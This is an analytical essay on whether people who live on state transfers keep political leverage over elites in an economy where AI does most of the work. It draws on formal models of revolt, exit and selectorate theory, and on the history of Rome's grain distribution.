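# Do populations that depend on transfers keep political leverage over elites?

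## What transfers, dependence and leverage mean

States have supported part of their population since antiquity, from free grain in ancient Rome to modern pensions, unemployment benefits and public health care. Most recipients also had something the powerful wanted, such as labour, taxes, military service or votes. If rulers and owners no longer need people's work, taxes or military service, what stops them from cutting the payments, or from paying on schedule and ignoring the recipients in everything else?

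In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, the blogger Borretti asks whether people who depend on transfers would keep political leverage in an economy where AI does most of the work. Ordinary workers have leverage now because truck drivers can halt an economy by striking, police can stand back while a protest brings down a government, and soldiers can mutiny. Someone whose only economic role is to collect a monthly payment can do none of this, but may still have power. Borretti counts the retired generation, who also don't work, as the most powerful group in every Western country.

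### Transfers and transfer dependence

National accountants class every transaction as either an exchange or a transfer. In an exchange, according to the IMF's draft manual on international accounts, each side provides something of economic value and receives something of corresponding value. In a transfer, one side provides a good, service or asset and receives nothing directly in return. The UN Statistics Division's draft standard for national accounts defines transfers the same way, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics calls them "something for nothing" transactions. Statisticians count taxes, gifts and foreign aid as transfers, but the question about leverage concerns only what the state gives people. Here, a transfer means money, food or services that the state gives a person without buying labour or goods in return.

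A soldier's wage is therefore an exchange, and an unemployment benefit is a transfer. Some cases fall between the two. The IMF allows for a transfer when a payment is worth far more than what is given in return, which would cover a government job that pays well for very little work. A contributory pension is also a transfer, since the retired person supplies no labour today, even though they may have had to work for decades to qualify.

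Transfer-dependent people or regions are those that would lose most of their living standard if transfers stopped. Researchers can't observe that loss while the payments continue, so they usually measure the share of income that comes from transfers. *The Great "Transfer"-mation* (Fikri, Eckhardt and Glasner, 2024) puts that share at 17.6 percent of personal income in the United States in 2022, up from 8.2 percent in 1970. It ranges from about 5 percent in San Mateo, California, to close to half in parts of eastern Kentucky. The proportion of American counties that drew a quarter or more of their income from transfers rose from less than 1 percent in 1970 to 53 percent in 2022.

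A quarter of income is a large share, but it is far less than most of a living standard, and few of those counties are transfer-dependent in the strict sense. The share also depends as much on what people earn as on what the state pays. Fikri and colleagues found that 95 percent of counties receive between $9,000 and $18,000 per head in transfers, while other income ranges from $23,000 to $69,000. A county with a high share often has ordinary transfers and low wages.

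### Elites, leverage and being needed

Elites are the people who control government, armed force or large productive assets. The sociologist C. Wright Mills wrote of those "who occupy the command posts" of major institutions, a phrase Frances Fox Piven used in a presidential address in the American Sociological Review (2008). Elites can come into conflict with one another, and people with little power of their own often gain from these conflicts.

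Leverage is the ability to make elites act differently by harming their interests or withholding something they need. It belongs to a relation between two parties. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) states that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B, and the two dependences can differ in size.

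A person is dependent on the state if they need what it gives, and unnecessary to it if elites need nothing they have. Either can occur without the other. A miner whose family lives in free state housing and eats state rations is heavily dependent, but elites need the miner if the country runs on coal. A hill farmer who grows all the family's food and pays no tax depends on the state for almost nothing, yet elites may hardly notice if the farm disappears. Transfer dependence threatens leverage when the recipient is also unnecessary. As Emerson's second variable implies, people can become unnecessary without changing at all if elites find another supplier. Conscripts, for example, lose leverage when a ruler can hire mercenaries.

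Elites may still ignore people they need. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) showed why with a simple game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. A government takes away a benefit worth 1 to a citizen, who can leave, protest at some cost, or put up with the loss. Keeping the citizen's loyalty is worth L to the government, leaving is worth E to the citizen, and putting up with the loss is worth 0. The government gives the benefit back after a protest only if L is greater than 1 and E is greater than 0. If the citizen would stay loyal anyway, the government can keep both the benefit and the loyalty, however much it values that loyalty. In this model, leaving includes emigrating, voting for the opposition, working less or moving savings.

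Transfers can therefore weaken a person's position in two ways. L is lower for people who supply no labour or tax, and E is lower for people who would forfeit the rest of a pension by leaving. A recipient with a free and secret vote can avoid the second problem by voting against the government, which forfeits nothing.

People without wealth or office have drawn on several sources of leverage:

- Withholding labour: if maids and nannies stay at home, as an interview in the sociology magazine Global Dialogue points out, the lawyers and managers who employ them may be unable to work.
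- Withholding taxes: people with savings can move them when the government raises the rate, one of the forms of exit that Clark and colleagues list.
- Military service: Piven credits the movement against the Vietnam War, and especially the soldiers in it, with bringing that war to an end.
- Votes: in the early 1960s Democratic politicians relied on large blocs of black voters in Detroit and Chicago, as Brecher notes, and southern segregation put those votes at risk.
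- Riot and disruption: crowds in late medieval cities, on Piven's account, forced the authorities to set up early systems of poor relief.
- Emigration: when Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, East Germans gained a way out, and people who had long kept quiet filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin.
- Allies within the elite: the Kennedy administration, which worried about opinion in newly independent African countries, gave the civil rights movement cautious support.

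A strike withholds labour, which employers need whatever the law says. Recipients' votes matter to politicians only while the politicians, and the soldiers and officials under them, respect the count. *Transformative nonviolence power and social change* discusses the work of Gene Sharp, the theorist of nonviolent action, who held that rulers depend on the consent of both the general population and the people who run the institutions and carry out the repression. Even a group with nothing to withhold may therefore be safe for as long as the police refuse to act against it.

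People can also have a source of leverage without being able to use it. Piven argues that they must first see that elites depend on them, act together, break rules that exist partly to keep them quiet, and get through the interruption of an arrangement they also depend on. Borretti reduces this to a formula in which power requires coordination and either violence or work. Medieval peasants grew all the food and so had plenty to withhold, but they were scattered and illiterate, which made it hard to coordinate. For recipients, the hardest of Piven's requirements is probably getting through the interruption. Strikers can live on savings or a union fund for a few weeks, but people whose rent comes from the state have to confront the institution that pays it.

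### Keeping the payment and keeping a say

Recipients can win or lose security of payment, which is the ability to prevent a cut to their transfer. They can also win or lose political say, which is influence over who rules and what rulers decide beyond the transfer itself.

A population can have a secure payment without having a political say, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a district's fishery has collapsed and every household lives on a monthly payment fixed by law. A new government abolishes the district's elected council, redraws the electoral map so that the district's votes never decide a seat, and leases the harbour to a mining company over the residents' objections. But when the finance minister tries to cut the payment, a court forbids it. If the government instead leaves the council and the map alone, the district's members of parliament may help choose the prime minister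 and block the mining lease, while a majority from elsewhere still votes to cut the payment by a third.

Elites may prefer the first arrangement. Blattman (2017), in lecture slides on political development, says that elites facing a credible threat admit only as many people to their coalition as they need to defuse it. If a payment calms people without admitting anyone, elites may see it as the smaller concession. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a similar scenario, in which people stay prosperous but permanently lose influence over where civilization is going.

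A payment that continues is not necessarily secure. Elites may keep paying because the payment is cheap or because they are generous, and in those cases recipients cannot resist a cut if it becomes more expensive or elites become less generous.

### Four features of a transfer

Transfers differ in ways that could make them easier or harder to take away, and any comparison of Roman grain, oil money and a modern pension has to account for these differences.

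One distinction is between an entitlement, which the law owes to everyone who meets a fixed condition, and a gift, which an official can choose to give or withhold. The American lawyer Reich (1964), in *The New Property*, observed that government had become a major source of wealth and held that individuality rests on control over a share of material well-being. Resnik (2020), in *Constituting Security and Fairness*, recounts that Reich wanted the law to treat benefits as rights and not as "largess", and that the Supreme Court adopted part of the idea in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which required states to offer welfare recipients an in-person hearing before ending their benefits. A later article, *A New New Property*, concludes that such procedural rights did little for poor people and never gave them the security that landowners have.

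An entitlement protects a recipient much better from the officials who administer it than from the legislature. The clearest example is the case of Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant who had lived in the United States since 1913 and qualified for an old-age pension in 1955. The government deported him in 1956 for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and stopped his pension under a law that Congress had passed in 1954. A district court called the pension an accrued property right, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). It reasoned that Congress had reserved the power to "alter, amend, or repeal any provision" of the Social Security Act, and that the constitutional guarantee of due process would block a cut-off only if it were patently arbitrary. The Congressional Research Service (2014) still describes beneficiaries as having a legal entitlement whose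 amounts and conditions Congress can change.

Coverage also matters. A universal transfer goes to everyone, or to everyone of a certain age, while a targeted one goes only to people in need. A cut to a universal pension therefore also hurts people with savings, jobs and friends in office. American experience loosely fits the idea that this protects a programme. *A New New Property* describes repeated cutbacks in antipoverty programmes, and Fikri and colleagues found that income-maintenance programmes fell from 14.1 to 11.7 percent of transfer spending between 1970 and 2022. However, they attribute most of the growth in other transfers to ageing and health care costs, which would have raised spending regardless of the recipients' political strength.

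Who funds the transfer also matters. In a 1941 memorandum published by the Social Security Administration, the public-administration expert Luther Gulick recorded a conversation with President Franklin Roosevelt about the payroll taxes that finance American pensions. Roosevelt conceded the economic case against the taxes but said their purpose was political, because with contributions in place "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". He expected contributors to acquire a legal, moral and political right to their pensions. *Flemming v. Nestor* removed much of the legal right. The moral and political rights rest on having paid in, not on a court ruling, and someone who has never earned a wage has no contributions to cite. Recipients in a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its citizens, are in much the same position.

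Finally, who hands out a transfer can affect the recipients' leverage. MercoPress' *Buenos Aires clogged and in chaos under picket rule* (2009) reported that organizations of unemployed protesters accused the Argentine government of routing subsidies through groups loyal to it. If the accusation was right, this was clientelism, in which people receive benefits in exchange for support and risk losing them if they stop giving it. Local control of the money can also work in the recipients' favour. The Christian Science Monitor's *Argentina* found that some of these organizations used their members' welfare payments to fund protests.

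### What would count as a test

Almost everyone who has lived on transfers also worked, fought or paid tax at some point, or belonged to a family that did. American old-age pensions are an extreme case, since the law requires a record of covered employment. People can depend on the state for income even when the state cannot do without them. Their success in defending their payments is therefore little evidence about people whom elites have never needed.

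Transfer recipients who contribute nothing still live among people who contribute. Borretti points to France, where services make up about 80 percent of the economy, but workers in the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country by striking. Office workers and pensioners may owe some of their political weight to dockers and truck drivers. Borretti dislikes this argument because it is so hard to refute. If it is right, democracies could go on looking healthy until the last essential worker became replaceable. This worry is fair, and it applies to nearly all the historical evidence.

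The most informative episodes are those in which elites try to cut a payment or remove a right, and we can see what follows. This fits Emerson's definition, under which power shows only when one side makes a demand that the other wants to resist. Leverage is harder to judge in quiet periods. Clark and colleagues give the example of East Germany, which most observers thought was stable and fairly independent of its citizens until the citizens could leave and the regime turned out to need them. Recipients can also have strong leverage when no cuts are attempted, because a government that expects to lose a fight will not start one. Governments therefore mostly attempt cuts they expect to get away with, so a simple count of successful cuts will make recipients look weaker than they are. Natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident gives some people a treatment almost at random, help to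 avoid this bias.

The case of Nestor's pension comes close to testing whether people who depend on transfers keep leverage, and he lost. Deported foreigners had no vote, no labour to withhold and few allies in Congress, though they were also a tiny and unpopular group. Argentina's unemployed had no labour to withhold either, but they blocked roads instead, and Piven credits the blockades with forcing the government to introduce unemployment subsidies. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the blockades also angered motorists, and that this anger often outweighed the publicity gained. The blockades could work only because the roads carried other people's goods and the government was unwilling to clear them by force.

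## What formal models predict

Argentina's government could have cleared the roadblocks by force, but it paid the protesters instead. Economists and political scientists build formal models of this kind of choice by giving each actor a goal and a list of possible moves, then working out what each would do given what the others would do. In one well-known model, people's leverage comes from the damage they can do by revolting. In another, it comes from what they can withhold, and in selectorate theory it comes from whether a ruler needs their support to stay in office.

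### Redistribution under threat of revolt

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled a society in which a rich elite governs and the poor majority cannot vote but can revolt. Acemoglu's lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2024) give a simple version. The rich receive a share θ of all income. A revolt always succeeds and leaves the rich with nothing, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy, and the poor divide what remains. The poor have 1 − θ of total income without a revolt and 1 − μ after one, so they prefer to revolt if θ is greater than μ. If the threat is constant and taxation wastes nothing, the rich can prevent a revolt by transferring θ − μ of total income to the poor.

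Suppose mean income is 100, the poor are 90 percent of the population, the rich receive 60 percent of total income (θ = 0.6), and a revolt would destroy 40 percent of total income (μ = 0.4). Each poor person earns 44.4 and each rich person 600. After a revolt each poor person would have 66.7, so to prevent one the rich must transfer 22.2 to each poor person, which costs each rich person 200. In the model they do this with a flat tax on all incomes and an equal payment to everyone, much like a universal basic income. Here the tax rate is 40 percent, and a poor person pays 17.8 and receives 40.

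The rich can also use repression, which always works in the model but uses up a share κ of everyone's income. They choose it when it costs them less than the transfer would, which happens when κ is below (θ − μ)/θ. The table compares the example with two cases in which the poor have lost their wages and total output has stayed the same, so θ is 1.

| | Wage of a poor person | Income after a revolt | Transfer needed | The rich repress if it costs less than |
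|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.6, μ = 0.4 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 22.2 | 33% of their income |
| θ = 1, μ = 0.4 | 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 60% of their income |
| θ = 1, μ = 0.9 | 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 10% of their income |

Losing their wages gives people more reason to revolt. People who earn 44.4 would not revolt to get 11.1, but people who earn nothing would. The loss of wages also raises how much the rich can save by using force. Suppose repression costs the rich half their income and μ is 0.4. While the poor earn wages, a rich person keeps 300 by repressing and 400 by paying, so they pay. Once the wages have gone to the rich, a rich person keeps 500 by repressing and still keeps 400 by paying, so they repress.

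When μ is 0.4, the poor end up with 66.7 whether or not they have wages, because the transfer raises their income only to what they could take by revolting. Wages matter when revolt is a weak threat. If μ is 0.9, workers get no transfer but still earn 44.4, while people without wages get 11.1. These figures assume fixed output. If the economy grew tenfold, 11.1 would become 111, and people without wages would live much better than the workers did on 44.4, but would still receive only a tenth of output.

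What happens to them therefore depends on the costs of revolt and repression, which the model takes as given. For instance, farmland would mostly survive a revolt, but rebels might not be able to seize a bank's foreign assets.

### Why a vote is a firmer promise than a payment

A transfer of θ − μ is enough only if the poor can threaten revolt all the time. People can usually organise only at some times, and in the model the rich stop paying as soon as the threat passes. This creates a commitment problem, because the poor cannot trust a promise that the rich will later have reason to break.

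Suppose, in the case with wages, that the poor can organise in one year out of five on average and value income a year away at 90 percent of income today. The rich could offer to level all incomes at 100 in every dangerous year. A poor person deciding now whether to revolt would value this offer as much as a steady income of 60, because the payments would stop in quiet years. Revolt is worth a steady 66.7, so even complete levelling would not prevent it. If the poor could organise every other year, a payment of 40.4 in each dangerous year would be enough. Elites can therefore pacify the poor more easily when the poor can organise often.

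Acemoglu also considers a version in which the poor punish a broken promise by revolting at the next opportunity. The rich then have some reason to keep paying in quiet years, although what they can credibly promise is still limited.

Extending the franchise, the legal right to vote, avoids the problem by changing who sets taxes in years without unrest. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001), that becomes the median voter, the person in the middle of the income distribution, who is poor once everyone can vote. The poor therefore keep legal power over taxes even after the crowds disperse. This also makes the vote more expensive for the rich, since voters keep taxing them after the danger has passed. If taxation wasted nothing, voters in the worked example would level all incomes, and a rich person's income would fall permanently from 600 to 100. Elites therefore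 concede the vote only when force is costly and nobody believes their promises, as Acemoglu and Robinson also argue in their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*.

Greater inequality makes the rich more willing to repress, because poorer voters want higher taxes. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality, because the poor have too little reason to revolt when inequality is low and the rich prefer force when it is high. A population without wages is at the extreme of high inequality.

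People who have the vote can also lose it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich can mount a coup, which costs them part of a year's income. Voters who expect a coup can lower taxes to make it less attractive, but if the coup would cost the rich little enough, even a tax rate of zero will not prevent it. Argentina introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912 and had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, while Britain extended its franchise in steps and never reversed them. The vote is a firmer promise than a transfer only where a coup would cost elites more than the taxes they would escape.

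Acemoglu presents another model, in which elites may not need a coup to keep their power. A small number of landowners invest in informal power, for example by lobbying. When citizens gain the vote, each landowner spends just enough more to keep the landowners' chance of getting their way exactly the same. This result depends on the landowners being few and each having a lot to gain, and it disappears if democracy limits what their money can buy.

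Village councils in the Indian state of Maharashtra may be a real example. Elections there are free, with little fraud, but landowners from the leading caste dominate politics and often undermine anti-poverty programmes. Wages are lower in the villages they dominate, even though farm profits are higher. The landowners in the model also want cheap labour, so they would have less reason to capture a government if they no longer needed workers, though they would still want to avoid taxes.

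### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people unhappy with a firm or a state can leave (exit) or complain (voice). The game by Clark and colleagues, introduced earlier, formalizes this idea. In it, a government responds only to people whom it needs and who could credibly leave.

Suppose the government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen whose loyalty is worth 3 to it. If the citizen protests and the government returns the benefit, it ends up with 3. If it refuses, it ends up with 4 if the citizen stays and 1 if the citizen leaves. A citizen who cannot leave expects the government to refuse and does not protest, because a failed protest would leave the citizen worse off.

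In an extended version of the model, the government first decides whether to take the benefit from a citizen, and it doesn't do so if it depends on that citizen and the citizen could leave. The most powerful citizens therefore never have to protest. Clark and colleagues use this result to explain why owners of mobile capital can have great influence while saying very little. The result also means that loud protests by transfer recipients are weak evidence of leverage.

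If the government cannot tell which protesters would really leave, it may give way to all of them, including those who have nowhere to go. With loyalty worth 3, it gives way when it thinks the chance that a protester would leave is at least one in three. A government unsure how pensioners will vote may therefore treat them all as possible defectors. Pensioners who have supported the same party for forty years lack this advantage because the government can predict their votes.

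A government can depend on one group and ignore another. Clark and colleagues cite Mexico between 1876 and 1929, where governments preyed on the general population but accommodated industries that relied on advanced technology and skilled people, who could take their abilities elsewhere. By this logic, a government's dependence on engineers does not protect transfer recipients unless the engineers take their side or the government values the recipients' own votes.

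### Selectorate theory

Votes and other political support are central to selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed with several co-authors. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate, of size S, as everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in office. In a country with a directly elected president, S is roughly all adults and W is half of them. In a military junta, W may be a few dozen officers.

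Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and bribes, or with public goods that benefit everyone. Suppose a leader can spend $1,000 either on cash for supporters or on a public good worth $20 to each person. If the coalition has 10 members, each can get $100 in cash, which they prefer to the public good. If it has 100, the cash comes to only $10 each, so they prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to supporters when there are 50 of them. People outside the coalition get the $20 benefit only if the leader chooses the public good, and the leader doesn't care about them in either case.

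A universal transfer resembles a public good because the ruler cannot reserve it for supporters. The theory implies that rulers who need many supporters will favour such transfers, while those who need few will prefer benefits they can give to supporters and withdraw from opponents. Clientelism distributes this second kind of benefit on a larger scale.

The theory also shows why a vote may be worth very little. Supporters who help a challenger into office have only a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition. If a ruler needs 10 supporters (W) from a selectorate of 100 (S), a defector has one chance in ten. If the ruler gives everyone a vote in a rigged system and S rises to 10,000, the chance falls to one in a thousand. Existing supporters then become more loyal, and the ruler can pay them less. Rulers therefore prefer a large selectorate and a small coalition. For transfer recipients,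 political leverage depends on whether a leader needs their votes to win, which the legal right to vote does not guarantee.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) added revolts to the original theory in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. A ruler who faces a restless population can offer more public goods or can suppress the ones that help people organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. Suppression also makes people less productive (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in the later article *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*), so it hurts rulers who live on taxes from work. Rulers who live on oil or foreign aid lose little by it. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's statistical tests, governments with such income responded to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while those without it provided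 more and moved towards democracy. This is one way the politics of the rentier state can arise. It matters for anyone without wages, because a ruler whose revenue needs no workers loses little by silencing the population.

The evidence for the original theory is much weaker than first thought. The method used to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy in general credited everything the two had in common to coalition size. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, reran the analysis with democracy properly included. Of 70 reported effects, 28 lost statistical significance and 5 reversed direction but stayed significant. The original estimate that the largest coalitions add almost 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high. Another critique, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, raises doubts about whether the selectorate and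 the winning coalition mean much in autocracies that have no working rules for replacing a leader. The arithmetic of the $1,000 still holds, but it does not establish that coalition size explains most of what democracies do for their citizens.

### Where the models disagree

The models make different predictions about people who lose their wages. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, these people have less to lose and become more dangerous, so the rich have to pay them more or repress them. In Clark and colleagues' exit game, they become less valuable to the government, so it can ignore them. The predictions differ because the models treat the damage from protest differently. In the exit game, the damage has already happened when the government decides whether to respond, so it cannot affect the decision. That assumption fits a march or a petition but fits the Argentine roadblocks poorly, because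 drivers were stuck until the government paid or sent in the police.

The models also differ over whom elites have to satisfy. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single bloc, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that this leaves no room for a ruler to buy off only some of them. A government could pay the likely organisers of a revolt and leave everyone else with little. This would be much cheaper than a transfer to 90 percent of the population, which suggests that the worked example overstates what an unorganised majority could obtain.

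Most of this work leaves out the problem of organising. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can enjoy the gains of a revolt without taking part, and Clark and colleagues explicitly set collective action aside. Organising may be the main problem for transfer recipients, who are paid at home and have no shared place like the factory, where workers meet and can build a union. However, people who can't leave have more reason to organise than people who can, which complicates the claim that exit is always a source of strength.

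The models also mostly leave out norms. Their rulers and owners care about income or office, and none of them pays a pension because the law requires it or because cutting it would be shameful. In Acemoglu's slides, repression always succeeds at a known cost, and soldiers never refuse to fire on their neighbours. Norms like these could protect people who have nothing to bargain with. They could also erode over a few generations if elites had no other reason to uphold them, and none of the models can predict how fast.

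The simple revolt model also leaves out divisions among elites, because it treats the rich as one player. Acemoglu mentions rival theories in which the vote spreads because part of the elite gains from it. Lizzeri and Persico, for example, suggested that a broader franchise can reduce clientelism that harms the elite. Later work on selectorate theory allows for threats from both the masses and rival elites. Smith (2023) finds that the direction of institutional change depends on which threat to the leader is greater. When both are high, leaders have to gamble on which is worse, and institutions become very unstable. A population without wages might gain from such instability, but it could not rely on it happening.

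### How the revolt model has fared against data

The claim that fear of revolt leads elites to extend the vote has decent support. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues examined nineteenth-century Europe, transitions in Africa, and Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. They found that credible threats of revolution systematically led to reform before any revolution took place.

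Unrest and reform might share a cause, such as industrial growth. Acemoglu explains that Aidt and Jensen addressed this by using events in neighbouring countries, weighted by distance, as an outside source of change. This helps, but news of those events could also have persuaded a government that reform was safe, without frightening it.

The model's predictions about inequality have held up less well. According to the review by Clark and colleagues, most studies find no relationship between inequality and democracy. Only about half of the transitions in the wave of democratisation that began in the 1970s show signs of conflict between rich and poor over distribution. The middle class was the key actor in most transitions, and its members would be net payers under the model's taxes. Ansell and Samuels found that income inequality favours democratisation while land inequality hinders it, which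 fits a theory based on mobile assets better than one based on people's desperation.

Even if people win the vote by threatening revolt, they may not get the large transfers that voters in the model would choose. Acemoglu reports, from work with Robinson and others, that democracies collect more tax than other regimes but have little or no effect on inequality.

None of these studies covers a population without wages. The crowds that frightened nineteenth-century governments were made up largely of people whose labour elites still needed, and some of whom they would later want as soldiers. Galor and Moav, whom Acemoglu cites among the rival explanations, suggested that elites may have extended the vote because they profited from investing in workers' education. Fear of revolt and need for labour both gave elites a reason to extend the vote in those cases, so their effects are hard to separate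 in the data. People without wages would have only elites' fear of revolt as leverage.

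## What ancient writers record of the grain distribution at Rome

From 123 BC the Roman state sold cheap grain to citizens living in the capital, and it later gave the grain away. Under the first emperors these citizens lost their vote in elections, but the grain continued for centuries. Most of them still worked for a living, so they were better placed than the people in the formal models, who have no wages. But they are an early example of people who kept receiving a transfer after losing their political say.

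### How voters won the grain

Roman officials had tried to steady grain prices since the first years of the Republic, the historian Devereaux writes in *Collections*. In 123 BC Gaius Gracchus, a tribune (a magistrate elected by the common people to defend them), passed a law that turned these efforts into a regular monthly sale at a low fixed price. The ration was probably 5 modii, or about 44 litres. Gracchus wanted the voters' favour, and revenue from the provinces covered the cost.

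Other politicians competed for votes with grain. Around 100 BC Saturninus proposed lowering the price of a modius of grain from six and a third asses (small coins) to five-sixths of one. Garnsey (1988) suggests in *Food and politics* that the Senate, the council of leading men, may have bought extra grain that year to counter him.

The sales stopped in 81 BC, when Sulla ruled as dictator, and Garnsey dates their return to 73. A nineteenth-century history on the website Ellopos cites a damaged text suggesting that a law of 78 had already restored the ration. It puts the number of recipients at perhaps 40,000.

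During a food shortage in 75 BC, a crowd attacked both consuls, the chief magistrates of the Republic, and chased them into a nearby house. The historian Sallust describes the attack in his *Histories* and gives one of the consuls a speech blaming the shortage on distant wars, which had left the state without enough money or ships to protect its supplies.

Sallustius also gives Macer, a tribune in 73 BC, a speech in which he treats the new grain law as a bribe. Macer complains that the nobles have valued the people's liberties at 5 modii a man, hardly more than a prisoner's ration. He tells citizens to "refuse any longer to shed your blood for them" until the nobles restore the powers that Sulla took from the tribunes. The wording is Sallustius's own, but the threat made sense because Rome needed soldiers for its wars in Spain and Asia. The dispute continued after the grain returned, and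 the tribunes recovered their powers in 70 BC.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Emperor and the Plebs* records that the tribune Clodius abolished the charge for grain in 58 BC, and the number of recipients rose to about 320,000. Free grain did not prevent shortages, and the following year a hungry crowd went to the Capitol, where the senators were meeting, and threatened to burn them alive. The riot helped put the general Pompey in one of the most powerful posts in the state. Cassius Dio's *Roman History* reports that the orator Cicero then secured Pompey's election as grain commissioner, with a five-year command in Italy and abroad.

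Julius Caesar, who had come to power by winning a civil war, cut the list of grain recipients by half, to 150,000. Augustus, the first emperor, fixed it at about 200,000. The list had been longest when politicians had to compete for votes. This fits selectorate theory, in which leaders provide more widely shared benefits when they need more supporters.

### What the ration covered

Devereaux estimates that a Roman household needed roughly 100 to 200 modii of grain a year. The ration was 60 modii a year, and Devereaux thinks each household received only one ration, which would have covered between 30 and 60 percent of the grain it needed. Recipients got the grain unmilled and often gave a baker part of it as payment. A family would eventually have starved on the ration alone, so it had to buy the rest of its grain, along with its oil, wine and everything else.

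Most recipients therefore had to work, many as day labourers who could not count on finding a job each morning. Suetonius, in *The Life of Augustus*, says that Augustus planned to hand out grain tickets only three times a year, so that collecting them would not keep people from their work. The people asked to keep the monthly distribution, and he agreed. Suetonius also writes that the emperor Vespasian rewarded an engineer for inventing a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it, saying, "You must let me feed my poor commons." The story may be invented, but whoever told it assumed that an emperor would provide for the poor through wages as well as grain.

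Losing the ration would have hurt these families badly, but many of them did not depend on transfers in the strict sense. The market supplied about 80 percent of the city's grain, so high prices could cause hunger even when the free grain arrived on time. The food riots under the emperors were mostly about shortages and prices. The riots are better evidence of what an urban crowd could demand than of whether recipients could have stopped a cut to the ration.

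### How the elections ended

Romans still fought over elections early in Augustus's reign. Cassius Dio describes riots over the choice of a consul in 21 BC, while Augustus was in Sicily, and takes them as proof that democratic government was impossible at Rome. People were killed in another election dispute in 19 BC, and Augustus responded by appointing a consul himself. Dio's account shows that people would still fight over offices that, as he notes, they had little power to fill.

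In AD 14, when Tiberius succeeded Augustus, elections moved to the Senate from the open field where citizens had voted. The historian Tacitus, in the translation on Classical Wisdom, writes that the people complained only "in mere idle talk" and that the senators were pleased because they no longer had to bribe and flatter voters.

The people had less to lose by then because, according to Tacitus, the emperor already decided the most important elections and voters' preferences settled only some of the others. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they would have given up a vote that still chose the government. They also lost some income, since candidates had paid for votes. Augustus had tried to stop this vote-buying by giving 1,000 sesterces on election days to each member of his own two voting districts.

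Soldiers behaved very differently that year. Three legions in Pannonia, on the Danube frontier, mutinied. A soldier named Percennius urged them to demand a denarius a day and discharge after sixteen years. He told them to act while the throne of the new emperor, Tiberius, was still "tottering". Tiberius needed these men far more than he needed civilian voters. Devereaux estimates that under Augustus the grain cost about 60 million sesterces a year and the army more than 400 million. He also dates the professional army to Augustus's reign. Once long-service soldiers did most of the fighting, an appeal like Macer's to refuse military service would have been much less effective in the city.

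The grain distribution continued after elections ended. Augustus had thought of abolishing it because he believed it led people to neglect farming. Suetonius quotes him as saying that he left it alone because he was sure somebody would bring it back "through desire for popular favour". Popularity was evidently still useful to an ambitious man, even when votes no longer decided who ruled. Garnsey offers another reason in *Rulers of the world* (1988). He writes that Augustus had seen famine and crowd violence in Rome between 43 and 36 BC and could not risk seeing them again, and that his frequent gifts then set a standard that later emperors could hardly ignore. In the third century emperors replaced the grain with bread and added oil, pork and wine, and the distributions lasted almost until the end of the western empire.

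### What crowds could still win

In 22 BC floods, disease and famine struck Rome, and people blamed their troubles on Augustus not being consul that year. Cassius Dio says that a crowd shut the senators in their meeting place and threatened to burn it down unless they voted to make him dictator. The crowd then begged Augustus to accept the office and take charge of the grain supply. He tore his clothes and refused the dictatorship, but took on the grain supply. In his own account, *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*, he claims to have ended the danger within days at his own expense, and he does not mention the threat to the senators. The crowd got food, but its political demand was to give one man more power.

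Tacitus reports that high grain prices under Tiberius almost led to a riot, and that for several days people in the theatre made demands of the emperor with unusual freedom. Tiberius scolded the magistrates and the Senate for failing to control the protesters, and pointed out that he was importing far more grain than Augustus had. The passage, which MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces, does not mention any extra grain in response, but the protest did make Tiberius defend his record even though he faced no election.

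Claudius did much more. After a long drought, a crowd in the Forum shouted abuse at him and pelted him with pieces of bread, and he barely escaped through a back door of the palace. Suetonius says he then did everything he could to bring in grain, even in winter. He promised to cover merchants' losses from storms and offered large bounties to people who built cargo ships. Tacitus also describes this riot, and *Riot Control and Imperial Ideology in the Roman Empire* (Kelly 2007) counts his version among those in which soldiers restored order quickly. Even if soldiers did rescue Claudius, he still chose to spend money to prevent another riot.

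In 190, a crowd brought down Cleander, a former slave who ran the government for the emperor Commodus. Cassius Dio, a senator during that reign, writes that the grain commissioner worsened a famine so that people would blame Cleander. The protest began at the chariot races, and the crowd marched from there to the emperor's villa outside the city. Cleander's soldiers killed a few marchers but failed to stop the rest, and a frightened Commodus had Cleander put to death.

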